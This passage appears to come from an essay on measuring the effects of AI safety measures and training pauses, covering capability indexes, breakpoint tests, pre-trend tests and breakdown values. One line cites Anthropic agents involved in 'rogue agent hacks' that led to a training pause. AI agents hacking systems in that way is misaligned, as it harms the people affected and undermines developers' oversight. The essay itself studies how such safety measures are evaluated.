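OpenAI's pause was much narrower than a complete halt. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. If the paused work normally produced half of OpenAI's progress, two weeks without it would reduce progress by about 0.27 points, compared with 0.54 for a complete halt. OpenAI may also have made up some of the loss afterwards.

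An index of the best model anywhere may not register even that much:

frontier score = the higher of OpenAI's best score and everyone else's best score

The frontier therefore falls by OpenAI's loss or the lead it would otherwise have had, whichever is smaller. If its next model would have led by 0.2 points, a loss of 0.5 lowers the frontier by only 0.2, and if that model would have come second, the frontier doesn't change. OpenAI had set 10 of the 13 records, so a pause there should matter more than a pause at most companies. But in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by 162.5 to 161.7.

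Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, its closest rival, wouldn't work well either, because Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If both companies lost half a point to their pauses, difference-in-differences would give an effect of zero.

OpenAI's new safeguards could eventually set back its capabilities more than the pause, because the pause causes a one-off loss while the effect of permanent safeguards accumulates. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Nobody outside the company knows how much this slows research. If it slowed the growth of OpenAI's scores by 5%, from 14 points a year to 13.3, the company would lose 0.7 points in the first year and another 0.7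 in the second. An evaluator who found slower growth a year after the pause would therefore have to separate the effect of the pause from that of the safeguards.

### Which past should the forecast use?

A pause long enough to detect would still need a counterfactual, and the forecast depends heavily on how much of the past the evaluator includes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The last column extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes:

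| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Suppose developers slowed down for that year and the best model at the end of it had a horizon of 37 hours. An evaluator who used data since 2024 would conclude that the slowdown had removed more than half of the expected horizon. One who used data since 2023 would find no effect, and one who used data since 2019 would find that progress had seemingly sped up. The middle estimate isn't necessarily safer than the others, and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days.

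The doubling times also depend on which tasks METR uses. For the January figures, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. If METR had changed the tasks during a pause and compared new scores with old ones, part of the change in the estimates would have looked like an effect of the pause.

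Even with the same tasks, the statistical model matters. METR estimates a horizon h for each AI model by fitting

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. In a post in March, METR (2026) examined how much the horizons depend on such choices. The next table converts some of its results into weeks of progress, using the 89-day doubling time:

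| Change | Effect on the estimated horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Complete two-week halt | −10% | 2 weeks |
| Cap all tasks at 8 hours | −10% to −15% for recent models | 2–3 weeks |
| Correct a mistake that had flattened the fitted curves | Up to −20% for recent models | Up to 4 weeks |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | From 12 to 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 weeks |
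| Use only tasks that METR hasn't published | From 12 to 7.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 weeks |

The 15-minute result is odd because improving the model's results lowers its estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the curve slope more gently and extend further into the long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and cross 50% sooner. METR thinks task selection creates more uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, and it often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

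An evaluator can apply the same choices to every model, but this solves only part of the problem. Results for the newest models are the most sensitive to these choices, because few tasks are long enough to challenge those models. The newest models are also the ones that would show the effect of a recent pause.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

The evaluator could instead test whether the trend's slope changed around the time of the pause. Epoch AI has used this approach to look for speed-ups. A simple version is an interrupted time series regression with a change in slope but no step, except that the date of the change is estimated from the data. The software tries many possible dates, keeps the one that fits best, and checks whether the fit improves enough over a single line to justify the extra terms.

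Epoch AI placed a break in its index in April 2024, when growth in the best score rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, an acceleration of roughly 90%. It found a smaller break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, an acceleration of 40%. Epoch AI connects both with reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024, five months after one break and a month before the other. These dates are close enough for a broad account of the period, but a method whose dates can differ by six months is of little use for studying a two-week event. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

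Searching for the date also makes it easier to find a break that isn't real. If an analyst tested ten dates at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The analyst has to allow for the search when calculating the p-value.

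In April 2026 Epoch AI used a stricter check. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It then measured how well each curve predicted the following six months, added one more observation and repeated this. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems, didn't, though it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

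Testing how well curves predict later data gives much better evidence than a convincing-looking bend, because it penalizes curves that only fit the past. It still doesn't identify a single counterfactual. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. As with the accelerating baseline in the invented example, a small difference in curvature becomes a large difference in the forecast.

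The evaluator knows when a pause began but not when its effects would appear. Training that OpenAI postponed in August might have affected a model released in October or one released the following spring, and checking each release for a dip makes it more likely that one will turn up by chance. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which releases the pause could have affected and how much lower their scores should be if it slowed capability growth.

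### A faster pace and its cause

Even an accurate measurement of a change in pace doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic has had to deal with this problem because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. An evaluator has to establish both that progress is twice as fast and that AI caused the speedup.

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The baseline was Anthropic's progress up to October 2025 on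 its own version of the Epoch index.

METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models continued to improve at the faster rate, which makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace. With public models alone, thezvi thinks one could argue this.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. At the upper end of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is above the threshold. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually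 slow, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the choice of baseline.

Staff surveys did little to identify the cause. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a similar survey in May, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

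On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. The two positions are compatible, but the determination is partly a forecast, so it doesn't establish that AI had already caused a twofold acceleration.

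An acceleration like this could completely hide a pause. If the whole frontier stopped for two weeks and then grew at 28 points a year instead of 14, it would gain about 27 points in the year from the start of the pause. An evaluator who had extended the old trend would conclude that pausing had nearly doubled the pace.

### Records that would be more informative

Public scores are dated by a model's release, which can be months after training ended. METR learned of one Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased when METR wrote its report. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A delayed release lowers the public index for a while even if the company already has the more capable model, so an outsider could mistake extra safety testing for slower progress.

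With dated internal evaluations, we can distinguish a lasting delay from a temporary one, which we couldn't do with a single public score at the end. Suppose a company saves a copy of a model every week and tests it on the same tasks. The score rises by 2 points a week, then stays flat during a two-week pause. If it then rises by 2 points a week again, it stays 4 points below its original path. If the company used the pause to prepare better training and the score now rises by 3 points a week, the model catches up four weeks after the pause ends.

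Training logs would also show when each run stopped and restarted. Records of compute use would show whether the company left its chips idle or moved them to other training. Plans written before the pause would be evidence of what the company intended to do without it.

OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one and let some resume before others, so its records might contain a useful comparison. However, the workloads that restarted early differed from the rest in ways that could affect their progress, because OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first and applied the strictest requirements to Astra and to models built for cybersecurity. Restarting workloads with similar risks in random order would have made a much better comparison.

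Outsiders would probably have to rely on an evaluator with private access. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. The same objection would apply to publishing logs that could be used to measure how much a pause slowed progress, since those logs also show how a company trains its models.

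## What can be concluded when the underlying trend is uncertain?

When evaluators can't test a model with and without the measure, they have to estimate the trend or borrow one from an untreated group, and they may never learn what the trend would have been. They can still work out how wrong the assumed trend would have to be to change the conclusion. Researchers more often test the assumption, find no significant problem, and proceed as if it were true.

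### Passing a test of earlier trends

The usual test in difference-in-differences checks whether the treated and untreated groups were already moving apart before the intervention. Bilinski and Hatfield's *Nothing to See Here?* (first released in 2018) reviews, in its 2026 version, 51 studies published in two leading American medical journals between 2018 and 2022. The researchers in 18 of these studies tested for a difference in slope and treated the trends as parallel if the p-value was above 0.05. In 27, they plotted the two groups and judged by eye.

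A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the data are noisy. In the earlier example, the treated agents' rate would have fallen by 3 a quarter without the measure and the untreated agents' rate by 2, so difference-in-differences gave an effect of −12 instead of −6. If both groups' quarterly rates have random noise with a standard deviation of 2, a test on the six earlier quarters detects the difference in slope only about a third of the time, even if the evaluator knows the noise level exactly. About two-thirds of the time, the company would pass the test and report an effect that is, on average, twice the true one.

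Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, explains why a test for differences in earlier trends can easily miss one large enough to produce a false effect. Suppose there is one period before the reference period and one after it, both estimates are equally precise, and the intervention does nothing. A straight-line difference in trends pushes the two estimates away from zero by the same amount. If the test detects the difference half the time, the study will also report a significant false effect half the time, ten times the intended 5%. With several later periods the problem gets worse, because the bias keeps growing.

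To see how much this matters in practice, Roth looked for papers in three economics journals that plotted effects before and after an intervention. He found 70, and 12 had the data and estimates he needed. For each, he calculated how large a difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from a difference that large was often about the size of the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. None of the 12 papers reported how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

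Reporting only results that pass the pre-trend test can add further bias. Researchers often measure every period against the last one before the intervention. Suppose the treated group's unsafe actions were already falling relative to the untreated group's. The test is most likely to miss this if the treated group happens to have an unusually bad last quarter before the intervention. Later quarters then look even better than they should, because they are compared with that bad quarter. In Roth's two-period case, with independent noise and a trend that the test catches half the time, passing the test adds about 20% to the bias. In his simulations of the 12 papers, it added as much as 103% to the bias for the first period after the intervention and as much as 48% for the average effect.

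These simulations cover only published papers, and journals may favour studies with weak tests because those studies pass. Screening can also help by removing studies with very different trends. Roth shows that its overall effect on published work could be good or bad. A company that finds a large difference in earlier trends should take it seriously.

Roth's results are more worrying for AI than for most subjects, because the test for differing prior trends performs worst when the difference is accelerating. Such a difference is small before the intervention, when the evaluator could detect it, and large afterwards. A longer record from before the intervention helps. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, it is reassuring because a difference in trends had more time to emerge. But Roth points out that old data are useful only if the old causes still operate. COVID-19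 case counts from before 2019 would pass any such test but be worthless. Records of AI agents from three model generations ago may partly share this weakness.

### How far does the estimate move?

Bilinski and Hatfield replace the question of whether the trends differ with the question of how much a difference would change the answer. The evaluator estimates the effect twice, first assuming parallel trends and then allowing the treated group its own straight-line trend, which the regression fits only to the earlier periods. With a treated and an untreated group observed for T periods,

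first estimate − second estimate = (T / 2) × fitted difference in slope

In the company's case T is 12, so each unit of difference in slope moves the estimate by 6. If the fitted slopes equal the true ones, the difference in trends accounts for −6 of the estimated −12, with a 95% interval from −14 to 2. The ordinary test passes because this interval includes zero. But the interval also includes −12, so the difference in trends could account for the whole apparent effect, and the company has little reason to be confident in that effect.

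An evaluator can report the interval or set a threshold in advance for the largest change in the estimate that would leave the conclusion intact. This places the burden of proof correctly, because noisy data make the test harder to pass. But a strict threshold can make the test very hard to pass, even when trends are parallel. In Bilinski and Hatfield's simulations with parallel trends, the test passed 88% of the time when the threshold was the effect size that the simpler analysis had an 80% chance of detecting, and 12% of the time when the threshold was one-fifth as large.

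This test also avoids most of the selection problem that Roth found. The first estimate compares later periods with the average of all earlier periods, so one unusual quarter affects it less. If the errors are independent, passing the test adds no bias to this estimate. However, reporting the trend-adjusted estimate because the test passed can still add a large bias.

Bilinski and Hatfield applied their method to the 2010 US health reform, which let young adults stay on a parent's insurance until they turned 26. An earlier study by Akosa Antwi, Moriya and Simon had compared people aged 19 to 25 with slightly younger and older people and found no significant differences in their trends before the reform.

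| Change in coverage, percentage points | Parallel trends | Straight-line difference allowed | Movement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any insurance | 2.9 | 3.4 | −0.6 (−2.8 to 1.6) |
| Parent's plan | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.8) |
| Own employer's plan | −3.2 | −1.5 | −1.7 (−4.1 to 0.7) |
| Individual plan | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 (−1.6 to 0.4) |
| Government plan | −0.4 | 1.4 | −1.9 (−3.8 to 0.0) |

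The estimated increase in coverage through parents falls by almost half, although its 95% interval (1.2 to 6.1) still excludes zero. The estimate for having any insurance barely changes. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that more young adults had insurance, but much less sure how many had joined a parent's plan because of the law.

### Limits on how far the trend can stray

Allowing a straight-line difference replaces one exact assumption with another. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, let the trend depart from any exact shape and put a limit on the departure. Write δₜ for the gap that would have opened between the two groups by period t without the intervention, counted from the last period before it started. Then

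measured difference in period t = effect in period t + δₜ

Parallel trends means that δₜ is zero in every later period. Rambachan and Roth propose two main alternatives.

The first limits the size of later changes in the gap to a multiple of the largest earlier one:

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest earlier change between neighbouring periods)

With M̄ = 1, the groups can drift apart after the intervention at most as fast as they ever did before it. Rambachan and Roth consider this a natural starting point when the periods before and after the intervention are about equally long.

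The second limits how much the slope of the gap can change from one period to the next:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M

With M = 0, the gap must follow a straight line, as in the second column of the insurance table. A larger M lets it bend more.

Either restriction gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals also allow for noise in the earlier data. The evaluator can then raise M or M̄ until the range includes zero. The value at which this first happens is the breakdown value, the smallest departure from the assumption at which the conclusion no longer holds.

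The published insurance estimates allow a rough calculation of how much the trend's slope would have to change to account for the whole 3.6-point effect. Suppose the gap in coverage through parents followed a straight line until February 2010, the month before the law passed, and its slope could then change by up to M every month. Over the 14 months when the rule was in force, the gap could have strayed from the line by an average of about 120 × M. An M of 0.03 percentage points a month would therefore be enough to remove the effect.

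Small monthly changes in slope accumulate, so M is much easier to judge as a multiple of the original slope. The fitted gap was growing by about 0.14 points a month before the law. If that slope had increased by the breakdown value of 0.03 every month, the gap would have been growing by about 0.77 points a month by November 2011, more than five times as fast. Using the lower end of the 95% interval, 1.2 points instead of 3.6, gives a breakdown value of about 0.01 and a final slope two and a half times the original.

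A limit on changes in slope suits gradual causes, such as customers learning to use an agent well, because they produce a smooth trend. A new model or grader can change the outcome overnight, which would violate that limit unless M is large. A limit based on earlier jumps is better in that case, provided that the earlier record includes some model changes.

Sometimes the evaluator also knows the direction of the error. For example, better monitoring that starts on the same day as a safety measure can hide part of the measure's benefit but can't create a false one. Rambachan and Roth's method can use this knowledge to narrow the range of possible effects from one side.

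### A tuberculosis drug in Tanzania

A different method skips the estimated trend and asks the evaluator to state a range for it. Hazlett, Maokola and Wulf (2019), in *Inference without randomization or ignorability*, call this a stability-controlled quasi-experiment. It applies when a treatment suddenly becomes available and some people take it. The evaluator assumes how far the average outcome would have drifted between the two periods if nobody had taken it. The formula is

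effect on those treated = (average after − average before − assumed drift) / share treated

The averages cover everyone in each period, treated or not, so it doesn't matter whether healthier people were more likely to choose the treatment. The two periods can also cover entirely different people. This approach would suit a company with an optional safeguard and changing customers, where nobody knows which of last year's customers would have switched it on.

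Hazlett and colleagues used the method to study isoniazid, an antibiotic that can prevent tuberculosis, in 26,715 people with HIV at 21 Tanzanian clinics. After the clinics began offering it, about 25% of patients received it. Fewer than 1% of those patients developed tuberculosis within a year, compared with 16% of the others. Adjusting for age, sex, date, HIV severity and clinic gave an estimated effect of −15 percentage points (95% interval −16.4 to −13.7).

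Before the drug became available, 13% of all patients had developed tuberculosis. If that rate would have stayed the same without the drug, and 16% of the patients who didn't take it developed tuberculosis, then those who did take it must already have been at low risk. Their rate without the drug would have been about 3%. The drug's effect is then only −2 points, and most of the original 15-point difference comes from who received it.

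The answer changes with the assumed drift:

| Assumed drift in the rate without the drug | Basis for the assumption | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simplest case | −2 (95% interval −10 to 5) |
| Up 0.5 to 1 point a year | Maokola's forecast | −7 to −13 |
| Down 0.1 to 0.5 points a year | Straight-line trend among patients not offered the drug | Small, not significant |
| Down 3% to 11% of its level a year | Exponential trend among the same patients | About 0 to +11 |

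Hazlett and colleagues concluded that the drug helped only if the untreated rate was rising by at least 0.5 points a year, which they considered plausible but far from certain. The estimate of −15 points from ordinary adjustment would require a rise of more than 1.2 points a year.

The results are sensitive partly because so few patients took the drug. The two groups of patients were about three years apart, so an extra 0.1 points of drift a year adds up to 0.3 points. Dividing by 25% turns that into a 1.2-point change in the estimated effect. A company whose safeguard reached only a quarter of its customers would have the same problem.

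The harmful end of the table can be ruled out without knowing the trend. Fewer than 1% of treated patients developed tuberculosis, so if the drug had raised their rate by 11 points, their rate without it would have been below zero. Hazlett and colleagues attribute such impossible values in individual clinics to sampling error. Setting sampling error aside, by the same arithmetic the untreated rate can't have been falling by more than about 0.25 points a year. This rules out the steeper declines in the table and leaves a realistic range from almost no effect to a large benefit, which is consistent with earlier randomized trials showing that the drug can prevent tuberculosis.

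### How much faster would the agents have to improve?

In version A of the invented example, the company's rate of unsafe actions averaged 24 lower after the measure than before it. Every agent had the measure, so the share treated is 1. The midpoints of the two periods are six quarters apart. If the rate would have fallen by r a quarter anyway,

effect = −24 + 6 × r

The measure helped unless r, the amount the rate would have fallen each quarter without it, was more than 4. The rate had been falling by 3 a quarter before the measure, so the breakdown value of 4 is one-third faster than the earlier trend.

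This calculation uses only the two averages. In the quarterly records, the rate was still falling by only 3 a quarter up to quarter 6. Any acceleration must have come after that, so it would have to be sharper to have the same effect on the average.

| Assumption about the rate without the measure | Average effect | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by r a quarter between the midpoints | −24 + 6r | r = 4 |
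| Falls by 3 until quarter 6, then by r | −16.5 + 3.5r | r = 4.7 |
| Falls by 3 until quarter 6, then the slope changes by up to M each quarter | −6 ± 9.3M | M = 0.64 |

In the last case, the rate would have to be falling by almost 7 per quarter by quarter 12. All three rows use the same data, so an evaluator who reports a breakdown value must state the assumption behind it.

The third approach also works well for the accelerating fall, where the measure had no effect but an interrupted time series gave an estimate of −3.6. The slope in that example changes by 0.2 every quarter. Extending the slope between quarters 5 and 6, and allowing it to change by up to M = 0.2 each quarter, gives a range from −3.7 to 0. The true effect of zero is at the edge of the range because the slope changes by the maximum allowed in every quarter.

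Version C is less reassuring because a fall of just 1 a quarter, starting in quarter 7, would explain the whole improvement. Readers would have to decide whether such a fall was believable after six quarters in which the rate had not moved.

Noise reduces the breakdown values further. With a standard deviation of 2 in each quarter, the raw difference of −24 has a standard error of 1.2, so version A's improvement remains statistically significant only if r is below about 3.6. If the company estimates the trend from the first six quarters instead of assuming it, the standard error rises to 3.1. The 95% interval then runs from −12.1 to 0.1 even if the trend is straight, which leaves no margin for acceleration.

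### Where could a plausible range come from?

The breakdown value of 4.7 a quarter is how fast the rate would have to fall for the conclusion to fail. It doesn't measure how likely such a fall is, so it is useful only if the evaluator has some idea whether the rate could have fallen that fast.

Earlier fluctuations are the obvious evidence to use, but a short record may contain no acceleration. In version A, every earlier change is 3, so M̄ = 1 gives a range from −27 to −6 and the measure seems safely beneficial. Real records also have the opposite problem because they are noisy. With quarterly noise of 2, measured quarter-to-quarter changes have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the largest measured change usually exaggerates the largest real one.

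AI capability has accelerated sharply before. Growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by roughly 90% in 2024. If the company's agents had started to become safer 90% faster from quarter 7, the rate would have fallen by 5.7 a quarter without the measure, and we would conclude from version A's numbers that the measure added about 3 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks. Safety may not follow capability that closely, but an acceleration of 57% would be hard to rule out, and that would be enough for the rate to fall by 4.7 a quarter.

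Other models and customers without the measure can provide a better range, especially if they cover the same months. The evaluator can use the slowest and fastest changes among them as limits instead of choosing one as the comparison group. A single release can produce a very large change, such as the doubling of the safe rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. A range that includes such jumps will often be too wide to support any conclusion about a measure that started in the same quarter as a new model.

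Even a paired test's result has to be reported as a range once the test is out of date. Parikh and colleagues show that if we know only that outcomes change by at most L per period, the range of possible effects after k periods is at least 2 × L × k wide. In the earlier example of four models, the approval rule had an effect of −18 on model 1. If its effect could change by up to L with each new model, the range for model 4 would be −18 ± 3L, which includes zero once L reaches 6, the amount by which the effect actually shrank with each model.

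Experts can also supply a range, preferably before they see the results. Before examining the data, Maokola, a doctor who knew the Tanzanian programme well, recorded a forecast of 0.5 to 1 points per year. He expected more testing to raise the number of reported cases. The trends in the data went in the opposite direction, and he had said he wasn't confident in his range. Still, recording it in advance prevented him from choosing a range that gave the answer he wanted.

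An AI developer could ask several people, including some outside the company, to forecast a range for the treated agents' rate of unsafe actions if the measure had never started. Nobody can check those forecasts directly, because nobody will observe the treated agents without the measure. But the developer can ask the same people to forecast ranges for customers who won't have the measure yet, then check how often the actual rates fall within them. If most fall outside, the ranges for the treated agents are probably too narrow as well.

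Some evaluators may prefer to assign probabilities to different trends rather than set hard limits, as Kwon and Roth (2024) do in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*. Hazlett and colleagues instead showed only the extremes of their range, so that readers could see every effect they would have to consider plausible. When a safety measure is contested, this lets a critic reject part of the range and still use the rest of the analysis.

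### What to record before and after

The company in version A can get −24 from its twelve numbers by leaving the trend out or −6 by including it, and it may have a commercial reason to prefer −24. Writing the analysis plan before the measure starts limits this problem. A dated plan, ideally held by someone outside the team, shows which analysis the company intended to rely on. The plan should also cover likely disruptions, such as a new model arriving halfway through. The company can still add analyses later if it labels them as additions.

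A complete report for version A could look like this, with an invented forecast:

| Item | When to write it | Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Before | Unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks, with the same definition and grader throughout |
| Dates | Before, then updated | Twelve quarters, with the measure starting in quarter 7; dates of every change of model, grader, monitoring and permissions |
| Trend models | Before | No trend; a step with a linear trend; a line fitted to quarters 1–6 |
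| Plausible range | Before | Without the measure, the rate would fall by 2 to 5 a quarter from quarter 7 |
| All results | After | −24, −6 and −6, with standard errors of 1.2, 2.3 and 3.1 |
| Effect over the plausible range | After | From −9.5 to +1, before allowing for noise |
| Breakdown value | After | A fall of 4.7 a quarter from quarter 7, compared with 3 before |
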